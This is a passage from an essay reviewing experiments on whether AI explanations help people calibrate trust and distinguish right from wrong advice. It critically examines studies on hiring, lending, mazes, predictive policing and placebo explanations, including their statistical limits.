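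Trust and reliance may even move in opposite directions. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people to guess whether old Eurovision songs had come first or last. Participants then saw answers from a supposed AI that was right half the time, and could change their own. Half of them also read explanations that ChatGPT had written around randomly chosen lines of the lyrics. These explanations were unrelated to how the answers were produced.

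Seven of the 40 people who read explanations switched to the AI's answer at least once, compared with ten of the 40 who read none. Yet people who read explanations reported more trust, with a median of −0.22 on a scale from −2 to 2, against −0.55 in the other group. The evidence is weak because only 31 people completed the questionnaire and the differences were not statistically significant. Fluent text may have made the AI seem more competent without giving people a good reason to change their minds about a particular song.

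A company would conclude that these explanations had made people more receptive to the AI if it measured only trust, but less receptive if it measured only switching.

### What a study of calibration needs

A study can show that trust tracks reliability only if it varies reliability, as Jacovi and colleagues' test of warranted trust does. Researchers can change the model midway, or they can give some people a good model and others a poor one. They also need a comparison group without explanations, because people might notice that a model is poor from its mistakes alone. Ideally, they assign people to the groups at random.

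Suppose a study tests two kinds of explanation this way and finds these average trust scores:

| | Good model | Poor model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 3.8 | 3.4 | 0.4 |
| Feature attributions | 4.2 | 3.8 | 0.4 |
| Counterfactual explanations | 3.9 | 2.7 | 1.2 |

Feature attributions raised trust in both models equally, so trust tracked reliability no better than before. An explanation that calibrates trust should widen the difference in trust between the two models, and counterfactual explanations tripled it. The husky experiment included neither comparison.

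The same table works for individual recommendations if one column is for right advice, the other is for wrong advice, and each entry is the share of that advice people followed. A study can then use one model throughout, as long as the model is sometimes wrong and people have some way of noticing when it is.

### When a study finds no difference

Studies often report that explanations made no significant difference to trust or reliance. Such a result means that the data are compatible with no difference, but they may be equally compatible with a large one. The confidence interval gives the range of differences that fit the data reasonably well.

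In their own experiment, Schemmer and colleagues asked people to spot fake hotel reviews with advice from an AI, and chose the reviews so that the AI was wrong about half of them. One group of 100 saw only the advice, while another of 99 also saw the words that LIME had picked out as important. RAIR was 30% without explanations and 39% with them. RSR was 72% without them and 69% with them, but this difference was not significant. Schemmer and colleagues concluded that people had not simply followed the AI more often, because that would have lowered RSR significantly.

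However, their figures imply a 95% confidence interval for the change in RSR that runs from a fall of about 10 points to a rise of about 5. A fall of 10 points would be as large as the rise in RAIR, and would suggest that the explanations had merely made people switch more, as in group B. The experiment doesn't show that this happened, but it can't rule it out.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* similarly calls the rates at which people overrode wrong advice "comparable", at 40.0% without explanations and 37.7% with them. Given the paper's confidence interval, the rate with explanations could be anywhere from roughly 32% to 44%.

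Researchers who want to show that two groups are about the same need an equivalence test. Before looking at the data, they choose the smallest difference that would matter, called the margin. They then test whether the data rule out both a fall and a rise of at least that size. At the usual 5% significance level, this means checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the margin.

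In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, average trust on a seven-point scale was 4.45 without explanations and 4.4 with them. The 90% interval for the change runs from about −0.33 to +0.23. The groups therefore count as equivalent with a margin of half a point but not a quarter of a point, so researchers have to choose the margin in advance. For RSR, the 90% interval runs from a fall of about 9 points to a rise of about 4, so with a margin of 5 points the experiment shows neither a difference nor equivalence.

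If people trust two systems equally when one deserves less trust, their trust has failed to track the difference. Researchers who report that trust in a hiring assistant stayed stable although it was biased therefore need to establish how large a fall in trust their experiment could have missed. Larger samples narrow the interval, but halving its width takes about four times as many people. With 400 people in each group and the same averages, the interval for trust in the hotel-review experiment would have run from about −0.19 to +0.09, and the groups would have counted as equivalent even with a margin of a quarter of a point.

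## Do explanations help people tell good advice from bad?

Reasonable evidence suggests that explanations raise trust slightly. The evidence that they raise it more for good advice than for bad is much weaker, and some findings suggest the opposite.

### How much explanations raise trust

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined the results of 90 studies in a meta-analysis. They found a correlation of 0.196 between explainability and trust, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.174 to 0.218. If half the people in a study saw explanations and half didn't, a correlation of that size would mean that explanations raised average trust by about 0.4 standard deviations and accounted for only about 4% of the variation in trust. Atf and Lewis call the correlation weak in some passages and moderate in others, but on the scale they cite, moderate correlations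 start at 0.3.

The studies' results also vary a lot. Atf and Lewis estimate that 78% of this variation comes from real differences between the studies rather than from chance. Based on their estimate of the spread, most similar studies would find correlations between 0 and 0.4.

Their rules for including studies could also easily have excluded experiments that counted how often people followed wrong advice. They searched three databases for computer-science publications from 2017 to 2024 that mentioned both "explainability" and "trust". From the 1,305 results, they dropped any that did not report statistics such as means, variances, correlation coefficients and the reliability of the questionnaire. An experiment that counted how often people followed wrong advice needn't have used a questionnaire or reported a correlation. Only 90 studies, or 7% of the results, were left. Sixty of them measured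 trust mainly with surveys and questionnaires, and the other 30 used methods such as interviews and observation.

Even a strong positive correlation between explanations and trust would not show that people trust an AI as much as it deserves, because the correlation doesn't account for how reliable the AI is. If explanations made loan officers trust a terrible model more, the correlation would be positive. It could also be zero when explanations work perfectly, because they raise trust in right recommendations and lower it in wrong ones, and the two effects may cancel out.

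Another meta-analysis looked at decisions instead of trust. According to Big Medium's *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful*, it covered more than 300 effect sizes and found that neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. Joint performance is closer than trust to what a bank cares about, but explanations could still help on some tasks and do harm on others, with the effects averaging out to near zero.

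### Early tests

In 2020, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy wrote that, as far as they knew, nobody had tested whether explanations help people decide when to trust an AI adviser's individual predictions. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* describes their two experiments. Participants read eight facts about a person from the 1994 US census, such as age, occupation and marital status, and guessed whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. Next to each fact, they saw how many people in ten with that attribute earned more than $50,000. They practised on 20 people, then judged 40 more, earning five cents for each right answer and losing two for each wrong one.

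The first experiment tested confidence scores on 72 people. Half of them saw a sentence stating how many times out of ten the model was correct about similar individuals. Zhang and colleagues had checked that these scores matched the model's actual accuracy, and they picked the cases so that low scores were as common as high ones.

Seeing the model's confidence scores clearly helped people calibrate their trust. People who didn't see the scores chose the model's answer about equally often whether its confidence was high or low. People who saw them chose it much more often than the other group when its confidence was above 80%, and about as often when it was lower. This held even for participants who had to decide whether to use the model's prediction without seeing it.

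The confidence scores did not improve people's decisions. On their own, participants were right 65% of the time and the model 75%. When the model was confident, people usually agreed with it already, so the scores changed few answers. When it was unsure, people also found the case hard and did no better than the model, so knowing when to doubt it didn't help them. The researchers tried to give some participants an advantage by telling them that their model didn't know anyone's marital status, the most important of the eight facts. But this model was almost as accurate as the full one (83% against 84% on ordinary cases), and the extra fact made little difference.

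The second experiment tested explanations by showing nine new participants a bar chart of SHAP scores for the eight facts. The researchers compared them with nine people from the first experiment who had seen only the prediction and nine who had also seen confidence scores. The researchers hoped the charts would show when the model was unsure, because the bars for and against then nearly cancel out. But people who saw the charts switched to the model's answer about equally often at every level of confidence, as did those who had seen only the prediction.

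Nine people are far too few to rule out a useful effect. The researchers also recruited these nine separately instead of randomly choosing which participants saw charts. The experiment therefore gives stronger evidence that confidence scores work than that explanations don't work.

Zhang and colleagues then had to account for Lai and Tan's experiment on fake hotel reviews, in which explanations had improved people's decisions. They looked at the results for right and wrong advice separately and found that explanations had made people accept both more often. This still improved people's scores because the AI was right 87% of the time, while people working alone were right only 51% of the time.

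In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) used an AI about as accurate as the participants, so that they could not improve their accuracy on average just by following it more often.

Across three datasets, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone, which researchers call complementary performance. Explanations did not increase this gain. They made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether it was right or wrong. Guo and colleagues' reanalysis of the law-school questions from this work is consistent with these findings.

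### Retired police officers and predicted crime

Mehrotra, van Delden and colleagues (2025), in *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system*, studied predictive policing, in which software forecasts where crime is likely so that police can decide where to patrol. In each of eight rounds, participants chose one of several hotspots on a map. They had investigation notes that pointed to one hotspot and stated how much experience they were supposed to have in the area. After choosing, they saw the AI's choice and made a final decision. They had three minutes to choose in each round.

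Two studies each split participants into four groups. One group saw only the AI's choice, while the other three also saw an explanation as text, graphics or both. The explanation gave the AI's confidence, the main factors behind the choice with a percentage for each, and a similar case from police records. The first study had 12 retired Dutch police officers, about three per group. The second had 180 people with no police experience, 45 per group.

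The researchers used four measures of appropriate trust:

- whether people followed right recommendations and rejected wrong ones
- whether they chose the AI when it was at least as trustworthy as they were and they believed it was better at the task, and themselves in the opposite case
- the switch percentage
- the agreement percentage

Explanations made no significant difference to any of these measures among the 180 lay users. The 12 officers showed no major differences either, but the researchers ran no significance tests on them because the group was so small. The switch and agreement percentages could not have shown much about whether people can tell good advice from bad, because neither accounts for whether the advice was right.

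Officers who saw text and graphics together did report more trust, averaging 61 on a scale from −100 to +100, compared with 41 for the other officers. Mehrotra and colleagues describe this as a significant increase, but one unusually trusting officer could greatly raise the average of such a small group. Lay users' trust did not differ significantly between the groups, although they rated graphics, with or without text, as more useful than no explanation.

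The study is a weaker test of explanations than its size suggests. Nobody can know which hotspot is the best place to patrol, so the researchers decided in advance which one would count as correct. They made the AI right in four of the eight rounds and the notes right in five.

| Rounds in which | AI right | Notes right |
|---|---|---|
| The participant supposedly knew the area well | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
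| The participant supposedly knew the area little | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| The AI had good data on the area | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| The AI had poor data on the area | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

The AI was right equally often whether its data were good or poor, so knowing the quality of the data would not have helped anyone spot its mistakes. The useful clue was in the notes, but every group saw those, including the group without explanations. Someone who followed the notes in familiar areas and the AI elsewhere would have been right six times out of eight. Officers averaged four right choices and lay users three. Lay users would have done better by always following the AI, and better still by always following the notes.

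The lay study was large enough to detect a medium-sized effect on appropriate trust but could have missed a smaller one. The researchers did not test whether the groups were equivalent.

Its title is also easy to misread. It adapts a comment by one participant in the study of retired officers. Mehrotra and colleagues chose predictive policing partly because other research has found bias in such systems, but they did not compare a biased version of the AI with a fair one. They therefore cannot tell from their results whether explanations expose bias, or whether people trust a biased system less.

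### Explanations that should have exposed the mistake

In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (2026), Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues gave people explanations that looked wrong when the AI was wrong. The 218 participants read the CVs of six applicants for a job as an insurance and finance clerk. An AI scored each applicant's suitability from 0 to 100, and participants then gave their own score. The researchers treated earlier ratings by six graduate students in organisational psychology as the truth. The AI's scores were accurate for three applicants and 40% too low for the other three.

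Half the participants also saw a bar chart of how five things had affected the score: work experience, education, final grade, office software skills and English. When the score was too low, the bars were too low as well. One chart showed that an applicant's final grade had greatly lowered their score, although the CV showed that the grade was above average. Anyone who compared the chart with the CV could see that something had gone wrong. In terms of Bayes' rule, these explanations were meant to look odd much more often when the score was wrong than when it was right.

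People did react to the errors, as these averages for all participants show.

| | Accurate scores | Scores 40% too low |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 2.97 | 2.53 |
| How unexpected the score was (1 to 5) | 2.74 | 3.36 |
| Distance between the participant's score and the AI's | 14.7 points | 26.9 points |

The distances need careful interpretation, because even a person who ignored the AI would usually give an estimate further from a wrong score than from a right one. The ratings of trust and surprise are better evidence that people noticed something.

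The explanations, which were charts, did not help people notice more of the AI's mistakes. When the AI's scores were accurate, people stayed about equally close to them with or without charts. When the scores were too low, people who saw charts stayed closer to them than people who didn't, even though the charts contained information that should have revealed the mistake. People who saw charts also felt that they understood the AI better, with an average rating of 3.04 out of 5, compared with 2.58 for people who didn't.

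Self-reported trust gave no hint of this. Its correlation with seeing explanations was −0.01 when the scores were too low.

The finding on reliance comes from an exploratory analysis, so it needs to be replicated. Hunsicker and colleagues set out to test whether explanations make wrong scores more surprising and found no sign that they do, although they had written in advance that explanations might convince people instead of enlightening them. They report a p-value below .001 for the difference in the effect of explanations between accurate and inaccurate scores. Their test statistic implies a p-value of about .007, which is still fairly strong evidence for one experiment. They tested only one type of chart, and all the errors were large and in the same direction.

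Their results on surprise suggest that people may catch errors without help by comparing the AI's answer with one they already have in mind. In their statistical model, surprise accounted for the whole effect of accuracy on trust, and for about 5 of the 12 points by which accuracy changed the distance from the AI's score. But the researchers measured surprise without manipulating it, and someone who distrusted a score for another reason might also say that she hadn't expected it. They also departed from their original plan by moving surprise to the centre of their analysis while writing the paper.

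Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues also reported, in *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), that explanations can encourage people to follow wrong advice, though their evidence is less direct. They asked 200 people whether each of 12 cars was worth more than $15,000. The model advising participants was 98% accurate, so the researchers altered some of its inputs until half its recommendations were wrong. About half the participants saw SHAP explanations. On average, each participant dropped a right answer to follow wrong advice about once, and followed right advice to correct a wrong answer 0.6 times.

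People who found the AI more transparent were more likely to follow its advice, whether the advice was right or wrong. But the researchers did not control how transparent people found the AI, and those who already liked it may have rated it clearer and followed it more. Seeing explanations, which the researchers did assign, had a correlation of 0.04 with following right advice and 0.11 with following wrong advice. With 200 people, neither correlation is distinguishable from zero. Explanations may make people more gullible, but this experiment does not establish that.

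### Counterfactuals with ranges

Some of these failures might be due to the type of explanation. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) tested a newer type, the interval counterfactual, in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*. An ordinary counterfactual for a house price might be that the model would have valued the house €50,000 lower if its living area had been 90 square metres. An interval counterfactual gives a range instead, such as 85 to 95 square metres. Ranges are meant to give people a better idea of how the model behaves in general.

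The researchers assigned 236 online workers to one of four groups, which saw no explanations, feature attributions from SHAP, ordinary counterfactuals or interval counterfactuals. Everyone did three tasks:

1. They estimated the prices of 20 Dutch houses with the AI's prediction and any explanation in front of them, and then learned the true price.
2. They saw 20 more houses without the AI's prediction and estimated both the true price and what the AI would predict.
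3. For each of 30 further houses, they chose whether to let the AI estimate the price or do it themselves. Mistakes reduced their chance of winning a gift card.

In the first task, of the three groups given explanations, only the one with interval counterfactuals made significantly smaller errors than people without explanations. Röber and colleagues conclude that interval counterfactuals are superior, but their data don't establish this, because the three types of explanation did not differ significantly from one another. Ordinary counterfactuals only narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = .079).

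In the second task, no group predicted the AI's output better than any other. Any benefit from the explanations did not carry over to new houses.

In the third task, the interval group chose the AI for more houses than the group without explanations did, but only when participants saw all ten features of each house. When the researchers hid three of the features, every group chose the AI more than half the time, and the groups did not differ significantly.

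Handing more houses over to the AI was probably a good idea, because people tended to make larger errors when they relied on themselves. But participants made this choice before they could see the AI's estimate or any explanation of it, so they were showing a general willingness to use the AI, based on what they had seen earlier. Röber and colleagues also kept the model's accuracy constant, and they acknowledge that this leaves open whether the extra trust was warranted.

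### Where explanations have helped

Some experiments have found clear benefits. Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues (2025), in *Explanation Format Does Not Matter; But Explanations Do*, asked 213 people to adjust an imaginary machine to produce a perfect soft-boiled egg. The machine had six settings, including the egg's size, its starting temperature and the altitude, and people could change four or five of them. An AI recommended a value for each setting. Its explanations, given as a bar chart, a list of rules or a short text, showed which settings were worth adjusting.

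All three formats helped about equally. People with explanations succeeded more often, needed fewer attempts and felt more confident, without finding the task more demanding. They had up to five attempts at each of six eggs and received feedback after every one.

That feedback makes the task very different from approving a loan. Participants could try the AI's recommendation, so they didn't have to judge from the explanation whether it was right. Instead, the explanation gave them an idea of what to change next. The experiment is good evidence that explanations can help people improve on an AI's suggestion, but it didn't test whether people can recognise a bad suggestion before trying it.

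In *Impact of EXplainable AI on Trust Evolution with AI Error Severity* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), 280 people checked X-ray images of luggage with an AI that looked for threats. The AI first gave a run of correct answers, then made several mistakes in a row, either raising false alarms or missing real threats. Explanations either highlighted the part of the image that most influenced the AI's answer or showed similar images. The type of explanation affected how often people went along with the AI while it was making mistakes, so the choice of explanation can matter when trust should fall. But this difference does not show that either type is better than no explanation.

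Wang and colleagues also list favourable results from other researchers. Yang and colleagues found that visual explanations helped people and AI make better decisions together than either made alone. Leichtmann and colleagues improved both accuracy and appropriate trust by combining feature-based and example-based explanations. Chen and colleagues found that examples improved decisions but feature attributions did not. However, *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* reported a lower RSR with examples than with no explanation.

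In the favourable cases with the clearest designs, people either knew enough to check the AI or could see the result for themselves. Students in the husky experiment could see that snow is not part of a wolf, and people who compared the two newsgroup classifiers knew that the word "Posting" has nothing to do with religion. Wang and colleagues chose mistakes that someone without training could recognise by looking closely at the bag. People who adjusted the egg machine soon found out whether the adjustment had worked. Vasconcelos and colleagues likewise found that explanations reduced overreliance when they made the AI's answer easier to check.

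In most of the disappointing experiments, people had much less to judge the advice by. Online workers can't easily tell whether a stranger earned more than $50,000 in 1994, or whether a Dutch house costs €300,000 or €350,000. An explanation can show them that marital status or floor area strongly affected the prediction, but that sounds reasonable whether the prediction is right or wrong.

The hiring experiment doesn't fit this pattern. Participants had each CV in front of them, and to compare it with the bar chart, they only needed to know that good grades should count in an applicant's favour. Forty per cent said they had experience of selecting applicants, and accounting for this did not change the main results. Participants could have used the charts to catch the AI's mistakes, but the charts moved their scores closer to the AI's wrong ones.

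## Why do explanations so often fail to separate right advice from wrong?

Researchers have suggested several reasons why people miss an AI's mistakes even when, as in the hiring experiment, an explanation could reveal them. People may not read the explanation, may not want to know what is in it, or may not think checking it is worth the effort. They may also read it carefully and still have no way to tell whether the answer is right.

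### Unread explanations

In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) set out to compare different formats of explanation, but found how little attention people pay to explanations. Participants judged whether each of 15 Portuguese university students would graduate or drop out, supposedly so that struggling students could get extra help. For each student, participants made a first choice alone, saw the AI's suggestion, and chose again. The AI was right about 11 of the 15. One group saw no explanation, and the others saw which facts had mattered most to the AI's suggestion, shown as coloured highlights in the student's data, a bar chart or a text.

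To screen out careless participants, the researchers hid an instruction in one of the explanations telling people to pick the wrong answer. Of those who saw that explanation, 87% missed the instruction. People spent less than five seconds on the AI's suggestion in 44.8% of all cases, although this figure seems to include the group given no explanation.

The participants had passed an ordinary attention check, and the AI's help raised their accuracy from 65.5% to 72.3%, so they were not careless in general. The hidden instruction was in the easiest case, where they had all chosen the right answer and the AI agreed. Throughout the study, people took only about half as long over their second choice when the AI agreed with their first. That is a sensible way to save time, but it means a loan officer who makes the same mistake as her model is unlikely to read the explanation that could have revealed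 it.

When people disagreed with the AI, they had more reason to read its explanation, but they still weren't good at telling when it was right. They switched to its answer 48% of the time when it was right and 34% of the time when it was wrong. People spent about four times as long on text explanations as on a bare suggestion. Yet participants with no experience of AI who saw text explanations switched 76.7% of the time when the AI was right and 73.3% of the time when it was wrong. Participants with experience were better at telling the difference with the same explanations, switching 51.1% and 36.9% of the time.

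So getting people to read an explanation may not be enough. The evidence is only suggestive, because Spillner and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing the data, and because a text takes longer to read than a coloured table even if nobody thinks hard about it.

### Explanations people would rather not see

These participants lost only time by reading the explanations. A loan officer might have more to lose, because an explanation could show her that a profitable recommendation is also discriminatory. *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026) tested whether people avoid such explanations.

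The 2,512 participants (Rand, 2026, *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough*) acted as loan officers for a private US lender making real loans of $10,000. They saw pairs of unemployed borrowers. The AI put one borrower's risk of default below 10% and the other's above 90%, and participants could follow its advice or approve both loans. Some earned a fixed bonus, while others earned a bonus only if the loan was repaid.

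About 80% of participants chose to see the risk scores, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*. People whose bonus depended on repayment were more likely than the others to ask for the scores but less likely to ask for the explanation. They were 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid explanations, according to a summary of the paper, Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI*.

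These people might just have been hurrying to earn their bonus. To test this, Chan gave some participants files that listed whether each borrower's phone number was odd or even instead of the borrower's race and gender, a test planned in advance in *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (Chan, 2025). With these files, the difference between the two pay groups almost vanished. People seem to have been avoiding learning that the AI penalised women or borrowers who weren't white. Those who did learn this were more likely to override its recommendation.

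The difference is small, though, compared with the roughly 55% who declined explanations overall. Some people with a fixed bonus may also have wanted to protect their conscience, but many people probably weren't interested. Avoidance can't explain most of the failures in other experiments, where researchers put the explanation on the screen and nobody earned more by looking away. Avoidance is also more relevant to bias than to ordinary error, because the AI's advice in Chan's experiment was good for profits.

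A second experiment removed the moral problem. Participants considered a borrower whom the AI had labelled high-risk, perhaps because of a two-year gap in employment, and said how much they would pay for an explanation showing whether the gap was the reason. They then learned that the borrower had spent those two years in full-time training. This made the explanation more valuable, because they now knew to discount the label if the gap was the reason for it, but they offered 25.6% less. Their offers rose by 23.7% when Chan guided them through the logic. A loan officer who has information about an applicant that the model lacks may therefore skip the explanation when it would help her most.

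### When checking isn't worth the effort

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that overreliance is often a choice. People can accept the AI's answer, which takes no effort, or engage with the task by checking the answer or working it out themselves. They are more likely to engage when doing so is easy or when mistakes have serious consequences.

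Suppose a wrong decision creates an hour of extra work for the loan officer, and the model is wrong in one case out of five. Checking a recommendation then saves her at most 12 minutes on average. If a check takes 15 minutes, she is better off, from her own point of view, accepting the recommendation without checking. If an explanation cuts the check to five minutes, she is better off checking. But if the bank buys a model that is wrong only one time in 20, a check saves her at most three minutes on average, so she is better off skipping even the five-minute check.

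Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their idea in five studies with 731 people. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was normally right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's path drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall.

| Mazes | What the researchers changed | Effect on overreliance |
|---|---|---|
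| Easy (10 × 10) | Added a highlighted path | No clear difference |
| Medium (25 × 25) | Added a highlighted path | No clear difference |
| Hard (50 × 50) | Added a highlighted path | Lower |
| Medium and hard | Replaced written directions with a highlighted path | Lower |
| Hard | Raised the bonus for each right answer from 1 cent to 50 cents | Lower |

The highlighted path saved people little work in the easy mazes, which they could solve without help, but a lot in the hard ones. Directions such as "left, left, up, right" contained the same information as the path, but they didn't reduce overreliance compared with giving no explanation, presumably because they were tedious to follow through a large maze. In a small follow-up, the researchers coloured the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version followed a wrong suggestion.

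The last study measured how much people valued explanations. Participants chose between earning 100 credits for a maze with only the AI's suggestion and earning fewer credits for one that also came with an explanation. The researchers adjusted the lower amount according to these choices. People were willing to give up about 17 more credits for a highlighted path in medium mazes than in easy ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for written directions. They apparently had a fair idea of how much work each explanation would save.

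This is good evidence that effort matters, because the researchers controlled both the effort and the reward. But the explanations were unusually helpful, since anyone who followed a wrong path far enough would hit a wall and needed no expertise to see the mistake. It is less clear that effort explains the result of the hiring experiment, because comparing a grade on a CV with a bar on a chart takes only a few seconds.

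### Explanations that can't settle the answer

Even an officer with plenty of time can't check a recommendation if the explanation gives her nothing to check it against. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. The paper compares two tasks in which the AI explains its answer by highlighting text.

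In the first case, someone asks where Albert Einstein was born. The AI answers "Ulm" and highlights the sentence in a trusted source that says so. The reader can confirm the answer from that sentence alone. In the second, the AI is asked whether a film review is positive. It says yes and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects, but the review ends by calling the film terrible. The highlighted words are positive, so they make the wrong answer look right. To catch the mistake, the reader has to go through the whole review, which the AI was supposed to make unnecessary.

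In the hard mazes, as in the question about Einstein, finding the answer is slow but checking it is quick. Even so, checking helps less when the AI is wrong. A participant who sees the AI's path run through a wall knows that the route is impossible, but still has to find the right exit.

Fok and Weld see two reasons why feature attributions rarely allow this kind of check. The AI may have a sensible reason for a wrong answer, as when a lending model refuses someone with high debts who would have repaid. It may also have a bad reason for a right answer. If the model refuses a man because of his postcode, the loan officer may notice the bad reason and approve a loan that he then fails to repay. At best, she learns that she has to judge the case herself.

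An explanation can be useful without proving that the answer is right. Fok and Weld expect that a highlighted path covering 90% of the way out of a maze would still help. In terms of Bayes' rule, full verification is only the extreme case of useful evidence. But lending also involves chance. If two applicants have identical files and only one later defaults, no explanation of the model's output could have helped the loan officer predict which one.

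By this argument, when a reader is making a single decision, being able to check the answer matters more than whether the explanation is faithful. The sentence about Ulm would be just as useful if the AI had got its answer from somewhere else. Faithfulness matters more to someone trying to learn how the AI behaves in general.

Fok and Weld support their argument with a table of 29 tests from earlier research. In five of them, they judged that the explanations let people verify the answer, and in all five, people working with the AI did better than either the people or the AI alone. In 21 of the other 24 tests, the combination did not do better. In the remaining three it did, but it also did so without explanations, when people saw only the AI's recommendations and confidence scores. This pattern is striking but may be too neat, because Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification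 after the results were public, and the tasks differed in many other ways.

### Explanations as a sign of competence

People may also trust a system more because it offers an explanation, whatever the explanation says. Researchers test this with placebo explanations, which sound like reasons but contain no useful information.

The idea comes from a 1978 experiment by Langer and colleagues, described in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019). A researcher with five pages to copy asked people at a library photocopier for permission to go first. When the researcher gave no reason, 60% agreed, compared with 94% when the researcher claimed to be in a rush. But almost as many, 93%, agreed when the reason was "because I have to make copies", which is true of everyone in the queue.

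Eiband and colleagues looked for the same effect with a diet app. They asked 30 people to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad, but the app recommended salad for lunch. Ten people saw no explanations, ten saw real ones and ten saw placebos, such as a request to enter her age, weight and height "because the algorithm takes them into account". Trust ratings were generally higher with either kind of explanation than with none. Four people in each group that saw explanations chose the salad, compared with nobody in the group that saw none.

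With ten people per group, the difference between four salads and none could be due to chance (p is about 0.09 on a standard test for small samples). The placebo also had some content. It included a promise that the recommended meal would give the best result "since it was calculated by the algorithm", and the four people who chose the salad said they wanted the best result.

A larger experiment shows that people can be equally satisfied with useful and useless explanations. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) asked 189 people to work out when imaginary Americans should start claiming Social Security, the US state pension. After each practice case, participants saw the best age, and some also saw an explanation. A useful explanation might be that the person would live a long time and should therefore claim later to get higher monthly payments. A placebo stated only that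 claiming at 70 would produce the most benefits in the long run. Everyone then took a test without help.

People who saw useful explanations missed the best age by 2.52 years on average, compared with 3.05 for the placebo group and 2.87 for people who saw no explanations. Yet the two groups that saw explanations were equally satisfied with the AI, and an equivalence test ruled out a difference of half a point on a seven-point scale. However, the placebo group was not significantly more satisfied with the practice session than people who saw no explanations. The AI's answers were always right, so the experiment can't show whether placebo explanations make people accept wrong ones.

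Other results count against the idea that any explanation will raise trust:

- In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), explanations did not increase self-reported trust in any condition. Nonsensical ones reduced it for a classifier that was right 76% of the time.
- In Spillner and colleagues' Eurovision experiment, slightly fewer people switched to the AI's answer when they saw made-up explanations.
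- The written directions in the maze studies did not increase overreliance, as they should have if people had taken them as a sign of competence.

*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) found that adding text raised readers' confidence whatever the text contained. The readers were language models, so the result shows little about people.

A correlation in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* fits the idea better. People who used the AI's explanations more often in their decisions also reported relying on the AI more, while people who used the underlying evidence more often reported relying on it less. But this could be because people who already trusted the AI saw no need to look at the evidence.

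Explanations with no useful content seem to impress people sometimes, but the effect is too unreliable to account for most of the failures by itself.

### The feeling of understanding

People tend to overestimate how well they understand a device or process. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. Many people think they know how a zip works until someone asks them to describe it.

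Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for this illusion in people without technical training who saw feature attributions for individual predictions. According to Shymanski and colleagues, participants thought they understood the model well, but rated their understanding lower after taking a test on it. The test should not have reduced their understanding, so their first ratings were probably too high.

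For example, a loan officer who sees a model refuse three applicants, with high debts listed as the main reason each time, may conclude that it refuses people with high debts. But it might approve people with equally high debts if they have been in the same job for ten years. If she thinks she knows how the model works, she may also think she would notice if it went wrong.

There is less evidence that this illusion makes people follow wrong advice. The hiring charts increased people's sense of understanding and their reliance on wrong scores, but the first effect may not have caused the second. The interval counterfactuals for house prices sometimes made people more willing to use the AI without helping them predict its output.

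### Telling the causes apart

Several of these causes can affect the same person. An officer who finds checking tedious has a reason not to read the explanation closely, and may take its presence as a sign that the model is competent. The photocopier experiment suggests that people do this when they aren't thinking hard. *Do explanations increase the effectiveness of AI-crowd generated fake news warnings?* (2021) notes that the experiment's empty reasons stopped working when the request was a bigger imposition, while real ones still had an effect.

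The effort and verifiability accounts are also compatible, since checking is only worth the effort if it can reveal something, but they predict different effects of incentives. A larger bonus should help people use an explanation that is tedious to check, but it should do little for one that can't show whether the advice is right.

The sharpest disagreement is about whether reading explanations more closely would help. It should help if people rely on wrong advice because they skip the explanation, but it could make things worse if the explanation makes wrong answers look sensible. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) provides some evidence for the second possibility. Explanations increased reliance largely on wrong predictions, and people took longest to respond when the text was most persuasive. But the study didn't control how carefully people read,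 and both patterns came from exploratory analyses.

A better test would give people no explanation, a placebo or a real explanation, each with a small or a large bonus, and count how often they followed right and wrong advice. If placebos and real explanations increased overreliance equally, the mere presence of an explanation would be the likely cause. If a large bonus removed the effect of the placebo but not of the real explanation, people would probably be reading the real one and finding it convincing. To test for the illusion of understanding, researchers could also quiz half the participants about the model before they decide. If the quiz made people follow wrong advice less often but right advice just as often, overconfidence would probably be part of the problem.

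### Are poor explanations or artificial tasks to blame?

A defender of explainable AI could reply that these experiments used bad explanations, which is partly true. In the maze studies, replacing written directions with a highlighted path reduced overreliance, and the blue paths seem to have eliminated it. In Spillner and colleagues' student experiment, some of the explanations didn't come from a working model. The researchers had chosen the AI's answers in advance and calculated explanations to match.

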